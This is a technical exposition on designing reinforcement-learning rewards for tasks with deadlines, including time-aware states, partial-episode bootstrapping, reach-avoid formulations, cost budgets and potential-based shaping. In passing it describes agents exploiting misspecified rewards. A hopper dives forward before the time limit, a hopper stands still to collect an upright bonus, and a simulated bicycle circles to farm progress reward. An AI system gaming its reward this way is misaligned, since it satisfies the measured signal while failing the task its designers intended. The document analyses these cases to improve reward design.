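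With $\gamma = 0.99$, agents with and without a clock often performed equally well at first, but then the one without a clock stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' own progress. A walker that falls after 100 steps never reaches the time limit, but as it improves, it reaches the limit more often and so gets inconsistent returns from states that look alike. With $\gamma = 1$, this inconsistency is larger because rewards far in the future count in full, and PPO without a clock often became drastically worse as training continued.

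The learned values on a pole-balancing task help explain the difference. The agent earns reward for as long as the pole stays up, so the expected return should shrink as time runs out. PPO learned this decline accurately when the state included the remaining time, but without it learned a single average for the whole episode.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent with a time limit learns better if it can see how much time is left. They are weaker evidence about deadlines, because tasks such as hopping and balancing give rewards throughout the episode instead of one reward for finishing on time. Pardo and colleagues also concede that agents without a clock often do reasonably well. The limit may be so long that the agents hardly ever reach it, or they may be able to estimate the time roughly from something else they observe, such as the distance covered. A low discount factor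 also hides the problem, but it brings back the preference for earlier rewards.

They call their agents "time-aware". Kim and Chi (2021), in *Time-Aware Q-Networks*, use the term differently, for agents that account for irregular gaps between observations, such as a patient's blood pressure readings.

### Time limits that exist only in training

If the time limit is only a training cut-off, the state shouldn't include the remaining time. When an episode reaches the limit, the learning target should still include the estimated future reward, as it should for the robot practising in a simulator. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

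In the two-goal grid world, this change alone led the agent to head for the reward of 50 from everywhere, which is the best choice when time is unlimited. A simulated one-legged hopper, trained with the method in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to one target after another. It trained in episodes of 50 steps and did far better than standard PPO when tested over 1,000 steps.

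The method also helps agents that learn from a store of past experience. Without it, old records show episodes ending where the current policy would no longer be when time ran out. Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that large stores badly slow learning in one maze. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

By 2026, this treatment had become routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for learning from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for fast training on graphics processors, has separate rules for the two kinds of ending. But the mistake still turns up when engineers judge robots from recorded attempts. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses "truncation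 bias" to mean assuming that a robot that ran out of time would never have succeeded, an error that makes the robot look worse than it is.

Another remedy is to continue the episode past the nominal limit until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward still missing after $k$ extra steps by $r_{\max}\gamma^{k}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the bound falls from 100 to below 1 after 459 extra steps. This method relies less on the agent's own estimates than bootstrapping does, but it requires more simulation.

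Bootstrapping does damage when the deadline is real. Return to the car one slot from its exit with one step left. Suppose the engineers treat the end of the episode as a cut-off and leave out the clock. A car with unlimited time can stay in the queue until it gets through, so the agent comes to value its position at 1. It then compares

$$\text{safe: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1, \qquad \text{dangerous: } 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9,$$

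and stays in the queue. Its real chance of reaching the exit is 0.5, when it could have been 0.8.

### What the agent ignores after the deadline

Adding the remaining time to the state lets the agent learn a reward that depends on the clock, but the designer still has to choose that reward. If the reward is $60 - \tau$, the hospital robot will still cross the crowded courtyard when it has a clock, but it will estimate more accurately what it gains by doing so.

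The hopper's reward depended on how far forward it moved, and each episode was limited to 300 steps. When its state included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained a little distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive is the right thing to do if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but they note that such a policy is no use for hopping indefinitely.

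The cause is the line $V(s,0)=0$ in the recursion, which gives every state the same value at the deadline, whether the hopper is standing or about to hit the floor. A hospital robot could likewise drain its battery or end up blocking a fire door if its reward didn't cover what happened after minute 30. To discourage this, a designer can replace the zero with a value that depends on the final state, or continue the episode for a while after the deadline and penalise harm during that time.

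The hopper without a clock did no better. With $\gamma=1$, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

### The price of a larger state space

A table of values for 1,000 places in the hospital has 1,000 entries. If the state also includes the time left before a 30-minute deadline, the table needs 30,000 entries at one decision a minute and 1.8 million at one decision a second. Gathering enough experience to fill the table is a bigger problem than storing it.

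Harada objected to simply adding the remaining time to the state and running a standard algorithm, because the algorithm treats the corridor with 20 minutes left and the corridor with 19 minutes left as unrelated states, although driving along it works the same way in both. According to Pardo and colleagues, Harada's method, $Q_T$-learning, relied on rewards and transitions that don't change with time. A single observed step can then correct the estimates for every remaining time $n$ at once.

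The on-time reward fits this assumption, since a delivery earns 1 at any time before the episode ends. A punctual reward doesn't, because the same delivery earns different amounts at different minutes. A lift that slows down during visiting hours also breaks the assumption. Pardo and colleagues' version allows for such cases, but it has to learn about each point in time separately or rely on a neural network to find the similarities. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* also defines a version of Q-learning for problems that change over time.

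Updating all the remaining times together can also help keep value estimates from diverging. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate value function for each number of steps $h$ up to a maximum $H$, and each function learns from the one for $h-1$ steps. Ordinary bootstrapping updates an estimate using the same estimator, so errors can compound until the values diverge. With fixed horizons, the function for zero steps is exactly zero from the start, which gives the function for one step a stable target, then the function for two steps, and so on.

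The computation per step grows in proportion to $H$. De Asis and colleagues can skip most of the intermediate functions when only predicting the return of a fixed policy. With $H=900$, that cuts the work from 900 operations per step to 59. The shortcut doesn't work for choosing actions, because the best policy depends on the number of steps left. In the queue example, computing that the car should wait with two steps left requires first computing that it should overtake with one.

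A neural network that takes the remaining time as one more input avoids the extra storage. But it shares weights across all values of $n$, and the stability argument of De Asis and colleagues depends on separate weights for each. PPO learned well with a shared network in Pardo and colleagues' tests, so losing the guarantee may not matter much in practice.

More recent work looks for more compact representations. In *Addressing Finite-Horizon MDPs via Low-Rank Tensor Value Approximation*, Rozada, Orejuela and Marques (2025) treat the values as a block of numbers with time as one of its dimensions, and build it from a small number of simple patterns. They prove that their algorithms converge. This approach may not suit sharp deadlines, though. For example, if a robot in a straight corridor moves exactly one metre per step and has $n$ steps left, its chance of success is 1 if the goal is at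 most $n$ metres away and 0 otherwise. No small set of patterns exactly reproduces the resulting table of ones and zeros.

*Fast Non-Episodic Finite-Horizon RL with K-Step Lookahead Thresholding*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents an algorithm that looks only a few steps ahead instead of planning to the end, and picks actions whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. It learns faster than standard methods when the agent gets a single run with no restarts. With an on-time reward, however, an agent that looks three minutes ahead would see only zero rewards until it was three minutes from the ward.

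### Deadlines that differ from those in training

Suppose the robot has trained only on 30-minute deliveries, and the ward now needs a parcel in 20 minutes. If the robot's input were elapsed time, it would act as though it still had until minute 30. Pardo and colleagues mention that elapsed time is enough when the limit never varies, but they chose remaining time because it is more general. With remaining time as its input, the robot can start its countdown at 20 minutes.

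That doesn't guarantee a good policy. In training, the robot always left the depot with 30 minutes remaining, so it may never have been there with 20 left. Under Harada's assumption, training fills this gap automatically, because every step taken at the depot updates the values for all $n$. Without that assumption, the designer can vary the deadline between training episodes or start some episodes partway through. Pardo and colleagues say that their approach can handle varying limits, but they fixed the limit for each task in their comparison on control tasks.

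A longer deadline is harder to handle. With separate value functions, as De Asis and colleagues point out, the agent can keep those it has and learn the additional ones on top. Going from 30 minutes to 45 means learning 15 more, and the policies for the last 30 minutes stay the same. A single network can't be extended this way. If its input ran from −1 at the deadline to 1 with 30 minutes left, 45 minutes would be encoded as 2, which never occurred in training, so the network's output could be almost anything. One stopgap is to cap the input at 30 minutes, but the robot would then act as though it had less time than it does and might take a risk it could have avoided by waiting.

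Sometimes the deadline isn't known in advance. The patient's treatment might start whenever a doctor becomes free, and the robot would then need information that helps predict when. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schuette (2025) study episodes that end at random times, which typically depend on the policy. They show that this dependence changes the formulas many algorithms use to adjust a policy, so an engineer who replaces a fixed deadline with an uncertain one may have to change the learning rule as well as the input.

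## Reach-avoid objectives with a time limit

Even an agent with a clock needs a reward for arriving safely by $T$ that is no larger if it arrives sooner. Control engineers study almost the same task as the *reach-avoid problem*, in which the agent has to reach a target set of states without entering a forbidden set. For the hospital robot, the target set contains every state in which the parcel is at the ward and intact, and the forbidden set contains every state in which the robot has hit somebody or broken the parcel. Adding a limit of 30 minutes makes this the on-time objective.

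How to score a policy depends on whether the environment is random. If it is, for example because lifts stall and pedestrians wander, the natural score is the policy's probability of success. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, the policy either succeeds or fails, so engineers measure the margin by which it does so.

### A reward whose value is a probability

For a random system, the designer makes both sets absorbing and adds the remaining time to the state. The robot gets 1 when it first enters the target set and nothing at any other time, and $\gamma$ is 1. The return of an episode is then 1 if the robot reaches the target within $T$ steps without first entering the forbidden set, and 0 otherwise. As with the flat curve, its expected value is therefore a probability. With $n$ steps left,

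$$V^\pi(s,n) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{target reached within } n \text{ steps, forbidden set avoided until then} \mid s).$$

Changing any of these settings breaks the match. If the forbidden set weren't absorbing, the robot could knock somebody over at minute 5 and still collect its reward at minute 12. If $\gamma$ were 0.98 per minute, the value would be the average of $0.98^\tau$, and the robot would again prefer the unreliable lift to the reliable ramp.

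Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) prove a version of this result as Proposition 1 of *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*. They give the reward at the last step of the horizon instead of on arrival. In their model both sets are absorbing, so a robot that enters either one stays there until time runs out. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it is in the target set at the last step, and all other rewards are 0. The modeled robot is in the target set at that step exactly when the real one reaches it in time without entering the forbidden set first, so the expected sum of rewards is the probability of that event.

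The timing of the reward matters only when $\gamma < 1$. If the reward comes at the last step, its delay is the same however early the robot finishes, so discounting scales every policy's value by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. If the reward comes on arrival, discounting reduces it less for faster policies, which restores the preference for early arrival. Hoshino and Nakahira note that in practice programmers end the episode when the agent enters either set. The reward then has to come on arrival, and $\gamma$ has to be 1 to remove that preference. They point out that this is possible because the return never exceeds 1.

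Before this, researchers wrote the probability as a product. If $A$ is the target set, $B$ the forbidden set, and $X_k$ the state at step $k$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k \le T}\; \mathbf{1}[X_k \in A] \prod_{j=0}^{k} \mathbf{1}[X_j \notin B]\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. A single visit to $B$ makes one factor zero, and with it every later product. This approach goes back to work such as Summers and Lygeros's 2010 paper on a stochastic reach-avoid decision problem, which *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) cites alongside applications to aircraft collision avoidance and the evacuation of buildings. The product has its own step-by-step recursion, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms add rewards up and can't use it directly. Making $B$ absorbing does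 the same job as the product, and the reward becomes an ordinary sum.

### Two tests of the probability reward

As the time step shrinks towards zero, the recursion for the best success probability becomes a partial differential equation relating how the probability changes with remaining time to how it changes with position. Engineers usually solve such equations on a grid, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which normally limits them to four or five. Hoshino and Nakahira instead train a neural network, first on simulated attempts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and later with an added penalty wherever its output violates the equation.

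Their first case study is a particle on a line that has to reach position 2 within two units of time. Its motion is noisy, and the agent can push it left or right at a speed of up to 1. Always pushing right is best, and an exact formula gives the resulting probability of reaching the target in time. From position 0, this probability is about 63%, compared with about 16% if the agent doesn't push.

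Hoshino and Nakahira trained each of three methods ten times. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a good policy every time but estimated the probabilities less accurately. A method that relied on the equation alone failed in six runs, where the network came close to satisfying the equation with a nearly trivial function, so its training error was low despite the failure. The combined method succeeded in all ten runs and was about as accurate as the equation-only method was in its successful runs. However, the test can't distinguish the objective of finishing on time from that of finishing as early as possible, because pushing right at full speed is best for both.

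In the second case study, a simulated car has to get into a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. Its state has seven variables plus the remaining time. When attempts started anywhere in the state space, most ended without reaching the drift, so Hoshino and Nakahira had to begin with states close to the drift and widen the range later.

They then compared the network's predicted probabilities with the share of simulated attempts that succeeded. The mean squared error was 0.0657 for the ordinary method they started from and 0.0586 for the combined one. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 26 percentage points for the ordinary method and 24 for the combined one. The combined method was more accurate in states far from those the ordinary method had visited, but less accurate in states close to them. The proposition is exact, but an error of this size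 in the network's predictions could easily lead the agent to choose the worse of two routes whose chances of success differ by ten points.

### How narrowly a policy succeeds

Without randomness, the probability of success is always 0 or 1, which gives a learning algorithm little information. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, instead uses the margin of success or failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys how researchers have combined it with reinforcement learning.

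The designer picks two functions of the state. The function $g$ measures the distance still to go and is zero or negative inside the target set. The function $h$ measures danger and is positive inside the forbidden set. These letters and signs follow So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*. Other papers swap the letters or reverse the signs. Here lower is better, and the score of a policy is

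$$V^\pi(s_0) = \min_{t}\, \max\Big\{ g(s_t),\; \max_{k \le t} h(s_k) \Big\}.$$

For each possible arrival time $t$, the inner part takes the larger of the remaining distance to the target at $t$ and the greatest danger up to $t$. The score is the minimum of these values over all arrival times. It is zero or below exactly when the policy reaches the target safely. The value of a state is the lowest score that any policy can achieve from that state.

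The value satisfies a one-step equation,

$$V(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\; \min\{g(s),\, \min_a V(s')\}\big\}.$$

Inside the equation, the robot either counts itself as arrived or carries on, whichever scores lower. The outer maximum ensures that no later success can cancel a violation now. But nothing in this equation refers to a deadline, and a robot that arrives after a week satisfies it as well as one that arrives in ten minutes. To add the deadline, the designer puts the remaining time into the state:

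$$V(s,0) = \max\{h(s), g(s)\}, \qquad V(s,n) = \max\big\{h(s),\; \min\{g(s),\, \min_a V(s',n-1)\}\big\}.$$

Suppose the robot is 6 metres from the ward door, moves 2 metres per step, and has arrived once it is within 1 metre. So $g$ is its distance to the door minus 1. It must stay at least 1 metre from people, so $h$ is 1 minus its distance to the nearest person. It passes somebody at 1.5 metres after the first step. The calculation starts at the door and works backwards:

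| Position | $g$ | $h$ | Value if the robot starts with 3 steps | Value if it starts with 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 6 m away | 5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 m away | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 m away | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| At the door | −1 | −2 | −1 | – |

With three steps, the robot succeeds. Its narrowest margin is −0.5, set when it passed the person with half a metre to spare. With two steps, it ends up 1 metre short.

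Suppose the robot could also take a detour that lasts five steps, never comes within 2.5 metres of anybody and ends at the same door. The detour's value is −1, which is better than the direct route's −0.5. The robot therefore takes the detour if it has five steps left and drives straight on if it has three or four. With an earliest-finish reward, it would drive straight on in every case. The margin value also differs slightly from the on-time objective, because it ranks policies that all arrive on time, preferring those with more clearance. This will often be what a designer wants, but the ranking depends on the units of $g$ and $h$, and measuring one of them in centimetres could change it. Only the sign of the value has a fixed meaning, and So and colleagues point out that any policy with a value of zero or below already solves the reach-avoid problem.

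### Why the version without a deadline needs a discount

With a deadline, the calculation starts from $V(s,0)$ and finishes after $n$ rounds. Without a deadline, it has no starting point, and the equation may have many solutions. For example, if a robot stays forever in a safe place 6 metres from the door, where $g = 5$ and $h = -2$, the equation becomes $V = \max\{-2, \min\{5, V\}\}$, which every number from −2 to 5 satisfies. A learning algorithm could converge to −1 and wrongly class the robot as successful.

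Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a discount. In the letters used here, their equation is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{g(s),h(s)\} + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\, \min\{g(s), \min_a V(s')\}\big\}.$$

Like Gao, they interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends, the robot gets the score of its current position. For the stationary robot, $V$ must therefore be 5, which is correct.

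Taking a maximum or a minimum never widens the largest gap between two sets of estimates, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it, so each round of updates cuts the gap to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This makes the update a *contraction*, which means that repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting estimate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the gap to 1% of its original size.

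The discounted value is also conservative. The robot can always stop where it is, so the score for stopping can't be lower than the undiscounted value, and mixing it in never lowers the result. If the discounted value is zero or below, the robot can reach the target safely. However, a state may get a positive value even though a safe route exists. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with values of zero or below grows as $\gamma$ rises and approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1, under mild technical conditions.

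The direct route to the ward shows how much the discount matters. The last column uses a later equation:

| Position | No discount | Hsu and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Hsu and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Li and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 6 m away | −0.50 | 0.37 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| 4 m away | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| 2 m away | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
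| At the door | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation of Hsu and colleagues wrongly classes a robot three steps from success as unable to succeed. It also favours early arrival again, because lower scores are better and each extra step outside the target adds a positive term. If $g$ is 5, 4, 3 and 1 at the four points along the detour, the detour scores 0.97 and the direct route 0.37, so the robot takes the direct route past the person. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes the detour.

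Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an equation whose sign is right for every $\gamma$ below 1. They discount only the next value:

$$V(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\, \min\{g(s),\, \gamma \min_a V(s')\}\big\}.$$

Multiplying a number by $\gamma$ moves it closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. In practice, though, after many steps at a low $\gamma$, all values lie so close to zero that rounding errors can change the sign. Li and colleagues suspect that this is why their computed sets differed somewhat between discount factors.

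They also add an opponent, who picks the worst possible disturbance at every step. This accounts for uncertainty without using probabilities, but it can be a poor fit for deadlines. Suppose the robot has 20 minutes left. The ramp takes 25 minutes, and the lift takes 10 unless it stalls. An opponent could always make the lift stall, so both routes fail in the worst case. A worst-case analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer either, even though the probability of success is 0.8 for the lift and 0 for the ramp. Ganai and colleagues warn that preparing for the worst case can make solutions too conservative.

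### What the margin methods achieved in tests

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with a conventional sum of costs on a simulated point that drifts upwards, can only steer sideways, and must reach a box without touching obstacles. The conventional agent did reasonably well with a collision penalty as large as the reward for the target, though it often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty a tenth of that size, it learned much more slowly. In a second layout, with two thin obstacles, the margin agent was right nearly everywhere. Ending the episode at a collision helped the conventional agent near the sides, but in the middle it still failed to steer around the obstacles.

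The conventional agent had a discount factor of 0.95 and the margin agent one of 0.9999, so part of the difference in their results may come from how much weight each gave to later outcomes.

The exact solution is guaranteed to be cautious, but a neural network's approximation of it is not. In a simulated moon landing with six state variables, Hsu and colleagues report a false-success rate of 20%. A false success is a state that the network classed as safe but from which its own policy failed. For a simulated car, the rate was 7% to 8%. They therefore recommend treating the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before each action, a simulator plays the learned policy forward, and the robot takes the action only if the simulated run succeeds. This cuts the false-success rate to zero if the simulator is accurate.

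Li and colleagues also found errors in a problem with six state variables. Their policy succeeded from 85.4% of 1,000 starting states that the network classed as winnable. A penalty that made the network more pessimistic raised this to 91.3% but reduced the number of states classed as winnable by about a sixth.

### A budget that counts down

Many designers want something besides arrival, such as low energy use. So and colleagues handle this by giving the agent a budget, $z$, as part of its state. Each action uses some of it up:

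$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t, a_t).$$

A second extra variable, $y$, starts at −1 and switches permanently to 1 if the agent enters the forbidden set. The agent succeeds if it reaches the target with $y$ still at −1 and $z$ not below zero. This is the same as arriving safely at a total cost no greater than the initial budget, $z_0$.

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent practises with many different budgets and learns a policy and a value for each. In the second, a binary search finds the safe policy that can succeed with the smallest budget.

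If every step uses one unit of a budget that starts at $T$, the remaining budget $z_t = T - t$ is the remaining time. Suppose the hospital robot's courtyard and corridor were both perfectly safe and predictable. With a budget of 30, either route succeeds, as the on-time objective requires. If the designer also runs the second phase, which searches for the smallest workable budget, the search ends at 12 and only the courtyard is left. The second phase has then turned the deadline into an earliest-finish objective. A designer who wants to save energy before a deadline should keep two budgets, fixing the time budget at 30 and searching only over the energy budget.

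Fixing the time budget isn't quite enough. So and colleagues score the extended state by

$$\hat g = \max\{g,\; C y,\; -z\},$$

with a positive constant $C$, and train the agent to make this as low as possible. In their experiments, $g$ is −300 everywhere in the target set. With a cost of 1 per step and a similarly large $C$, the largest of the three terms on arrival would usually be $-z$. Arriving with 18 minutes left would then score −18 and arriving with 5 left −5, so the agent would learn to be early. Replacing $-z$ by a term that is −1 whenever any budget remains, and 1 otherwise, removes the preference.

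### Lower costs in simulation

In 2024, So and colleagues tested their algorithm, RC-PPO, on six simulated tasks, including a pendulum, a hopping robot and a small drone in wind. It reached the target about as reliably as the best methods of the time, with cumulative costs up to 57% lower. The other methods rarely reached the target without shaping rewards for getting closer.

An agent that doesn't have to finish quickly can use the extra time to reduce its energy use. In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. RC-PPO swung it back and forth to build up momentum, which took longer than the other methods' solutions but used much less energy. In the drone task, the cost included a fixed amount per step for staying airborne, and the lowest-cost policy was also fast.

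The usual alternative is to combine the reward for arrival and the cost in a weighted sum. In a small example from So and colleagues, no weight produces the best policy. From one starting state, the agent can reach a goal at a cost of 10 for a reward of 10, or another at a cost of 20 for a reward of 20. From a second state, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 for a reward of 20, or give up at no cost. The best policy takes the lower-cost goal from the first state and reaches the goal from the second. If the designer multiplies costs by $w$, the agent takes the lower-cost goal from the first state only when $w > 1$, and goes to the goal from the second only when $w < 2/3$.

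But the example only works because different goals have different rewards. With a reward of 20 for every goal and $w = 0.1$, the weighted sum gives the right policy in both states. The stronger evidence comes from experiments by So and colleagues, who trained PPO, a standard algorithm, with a wide grid of weights. No setting matched RC-PPO's combination of cost and reliability.

RC-PPO's theory assumes a deterministic system. When So and colleagues added noise to the pendulum's controls, the method still outperformed the others, but by a smaller margin. Without noise, their measure of additional cost was 35.3 for RC-PPO and 92.0 for the next best method that reached the target reliably. With the most noise, it was 132.9 against 150.2.

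Hoshino and Nakahira have since covered random systems, though without a running cost to minimise. A designer could combine the two approaches by adding the budget to the state of a random system. The value would then be the probability of arriving safely within the budget, and the designer would have to choose the lowest acceptable probability.

### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

Designers may describe all of the following as "reaching the ward by minute 30". The robot may have to be at the ward at some moment up to minute 30, or it may have to be there at minute 30 itself. Or it may have to get there in time and also avoid accidents until minute 30, wherever it goes after the delivery. Some episodes satisfy one requirement and fail another:

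| Episode | At the ward by minute 30 | At the ward at minute 30 | There by minute 30, and safe until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at minute 12 and stays | yes | yes | yes |
| Arrives at minute 12, then drives back to the depot | yes | no | yes |
| Arrives at minute 12, leaves, hits a patient at minute 14 | yes | no | no |
| Arrives at minute 31 | no | no | no |

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for timed requirements, has a different formula for each type of reach-avoid objective. In a reward function, the types differ in which states are absorbing and when the agent receives the reward.

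For arrival by minute 30, both sets are absorbing. Ending the episode at delivery has the same effect, so a programmer who does this out of habit has chosen to require only arrival by minute 30, perhaps without noticing. Li and colleagues state that their problem ignores any violation after the agent has entered the target set. A real robot keeps moving after that point, though. It may come through the ward door too fast to stop, and this would still be rewarded as a success.

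When the robot must be in the target set at minute 30, only the forbidden set is absorbing, and the robot receives a reward of 1 at the last step if it is in the target set then. Hoshino and Nakahira describe this change for a system that only has to stay safe throughout. The robot may arrive early and wait, or leave and come back, whereas under the punctual objective an early arrival is a fault.

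If the objective also covers accidents after delivery, the episode has to continue until minute 30, and the state needs one more variable to record whether the robot has delivered the parcel. At minute 30, the robot receives a reward of 1 if it has delivered the parcel and had no accident. The expected reward is then the probability that the robot delivers on time and stays safe until the deadline.

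Some tasks, though, need the safety constraint to end once the agent reaches its target. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mustn't enter a crossing until it has reached a position where other traffic can see it. If the rule against entering never ended, the car would never cross. Li and colleagues similarly argue that constrained reinforcement learning produces policies that are too cautious for such tasks because it enforces its limits at all times.

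### When a crash costs no more than being late

All the scores so far treat a collision and a late arrival as the same kind of failure, so an agent that is sure to be late has no incentive to avoid a collision.

In the Queue of Cars, a car two slots from its exit with one step left can't get there in time. Waiting and overtaking both earn 0, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either. A learning algorithm may settle on overtaking by chance, even though it carries a 10% risk of a crash.

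The margin value has a similar gap because it keeps only the best moment of an episode. A robot that gets within 2 metres of its target and stops has the same score as one that gets equally close and then drives into a wall. So and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since two policies that both fail to reach the goal can have the same value even if one is unsafe.

The simplest correction is to charge for crashes. Let an on-time arrival earn 1 and a crash cost $k$. Any $k$ above zero makes the hopeless car wait. A car one slot from the exit with one step left still has something to gain by overtaking, which gets it through with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it waits. Waiting is better when

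$$0.5 > 0.8 - 0.1k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > 3.$$

So the car stays in the queue only if the crash penalty is more than three times the success reward. With two slots to go and two steps left, the car needs to advance on both steps, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.85 times the success reward for its first move. If the penalty is between these two thresholds, the car waits on the first step and then, if it has advanced, overtakes on the last.

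The number $k$ sets how many more on-time arrivals justify one more crash. At $k = 3$, the designer accepts one more crash for every three more arrivals on time, which may be acceptable for a car in a game. The hospital robot with 15 minutes left can still succeed only by crossing the courtyard. If that route gives a 95% chance of delivery and a 5% chance of hitting somebody, the robot takes it unless $k$ exceeds 19. A hospital would presumably want a far larger $k$, but few designers can say whether they mean 100 or 10,000.

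A separate safety constraint avoids that choice. The designer maximises the probability of arriving on time among policies whose probability of a crash is at most $\delta$. For the car one slot away, a limit of 5% means overtaking in half of such cases, which gives a 65% chance of getting through. The limit is easier to explain to a hospital than an exchange rate is. But So and colleagues describe a problem with limits on cumulative cost that also applies here. If the limit is too tight, no policy satisfies it and training becomes unstable, and if it is too loose, it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

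A limit on the average collision rate can also allow very dangerous behavior in rare situations. Suppose a locked gate delays one delivery in 20, and the robot then crosses a courtyard where it has a 90% chance of running somebody over. If it never hits anybody on its other deliveries, its overall collision rate is 4.5%, within a limit of 5%. The designer can prevent this by applying the limit in every situation instead of on average. Even then, a robot that can no longer arrive on time loses no reward by taking as much risk as the limit allows, so a small penalty for collisions is still useful alongside the limit.

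The other remedy is to give late arrivals some value. Let a late arrival be worth $L$, a number between 0 and 1, and let the episode continue past the deadline. The hopeless car now has $L$ to lose in a crash and will wait. For the car one slot away, waiting is worth $0.5 + 0.5L$, since it gets through eventually, and overtaking is worth $0.8 + 0.1L - 0.1k$. Waiting is better when

$$4L + k > 3.$$

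Without a penalty for crashes, the reward for arriving late would have to be more than three quarters of the reward for arriving on time. With $L = 0.5$, the crash penalty would have to be greater than 1.

In practice, $L$ would fall gradually from 1 at the deadline as the delay grows. Since it only affects arrivals after $T$, it doesn't reward the agent for being early. It does change the objective, because the agent may now accept a lower chance of being on time in return for a higher chance of arriving at all. Without a separate penalty for crashing, the agent can lose at most the value of one delivery in a crash, so no choice of $L$ can make injuring a patient count as worse than losing a parcel.

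A graded lateness penalty is therefore right only where finishing late still has some value, as it does for a car that reaches its exit a minute late. If the treatment starts at minute 30 with or without the medicine, $L$ should be zero, and only a penalty for collisions or a limit on them will keep the late robot out of the courtyard.

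## Adding progress rewards without paying for earliness

An untrained agent hardly ever earns the on-time reward. Suppose the hospital robot needs 25 forward moves within 30 steps, and before training it is equally likely to move or stay at each step. It then arrives on time in about one attempt in 6,200.

Designers therefore add rewards for progress, but many of the obvious ones change the task. Rewarding each metre gained without penalising metres lost made the robot shuttle up and down the corridor. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle rode in small circles, collecting the reward for moving towards its goal without ever arriving. The agent can't collect a one-off bonus repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, points out that such a bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. If the lift is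 on time on 80% of trips and the ramp always is, adding 0.3 for reaching the lift door raises the lift's average reward from 0.8 to 1.1, above the ramp's 1. According to the paper, bonuses given at every step are a bigger problem in tasks that end, because they can favour longer attempts.

Some additions called shaping just reward finishing early. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies statistical tests that must reach a verdict within $N$ observations. It compares the plain on-time reward with an "early-bonus" reward of $2 - \tau/N$ and an "urgency" reward of $1 - \tau/N$, both for finishing at step $\tau \le N$. With $N = 30$, both would send the robot to the lift, whose expected reward would be 1.33 against 1.17 for the alternative under the early bonus, and 0.53 against 0.17 under urgency. The urgency reward also gives zero for finishing exactly at the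 deadline, the same as for not finishing.

### Progress rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that *potential-based shaping* avoids these problems. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For the robot, this could be minus its distance to the ward, so that the potential rises as it gets closer. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

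$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot gains reward by moving closer and loses it again by moving back. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\bigr] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot enters the state and with a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel.

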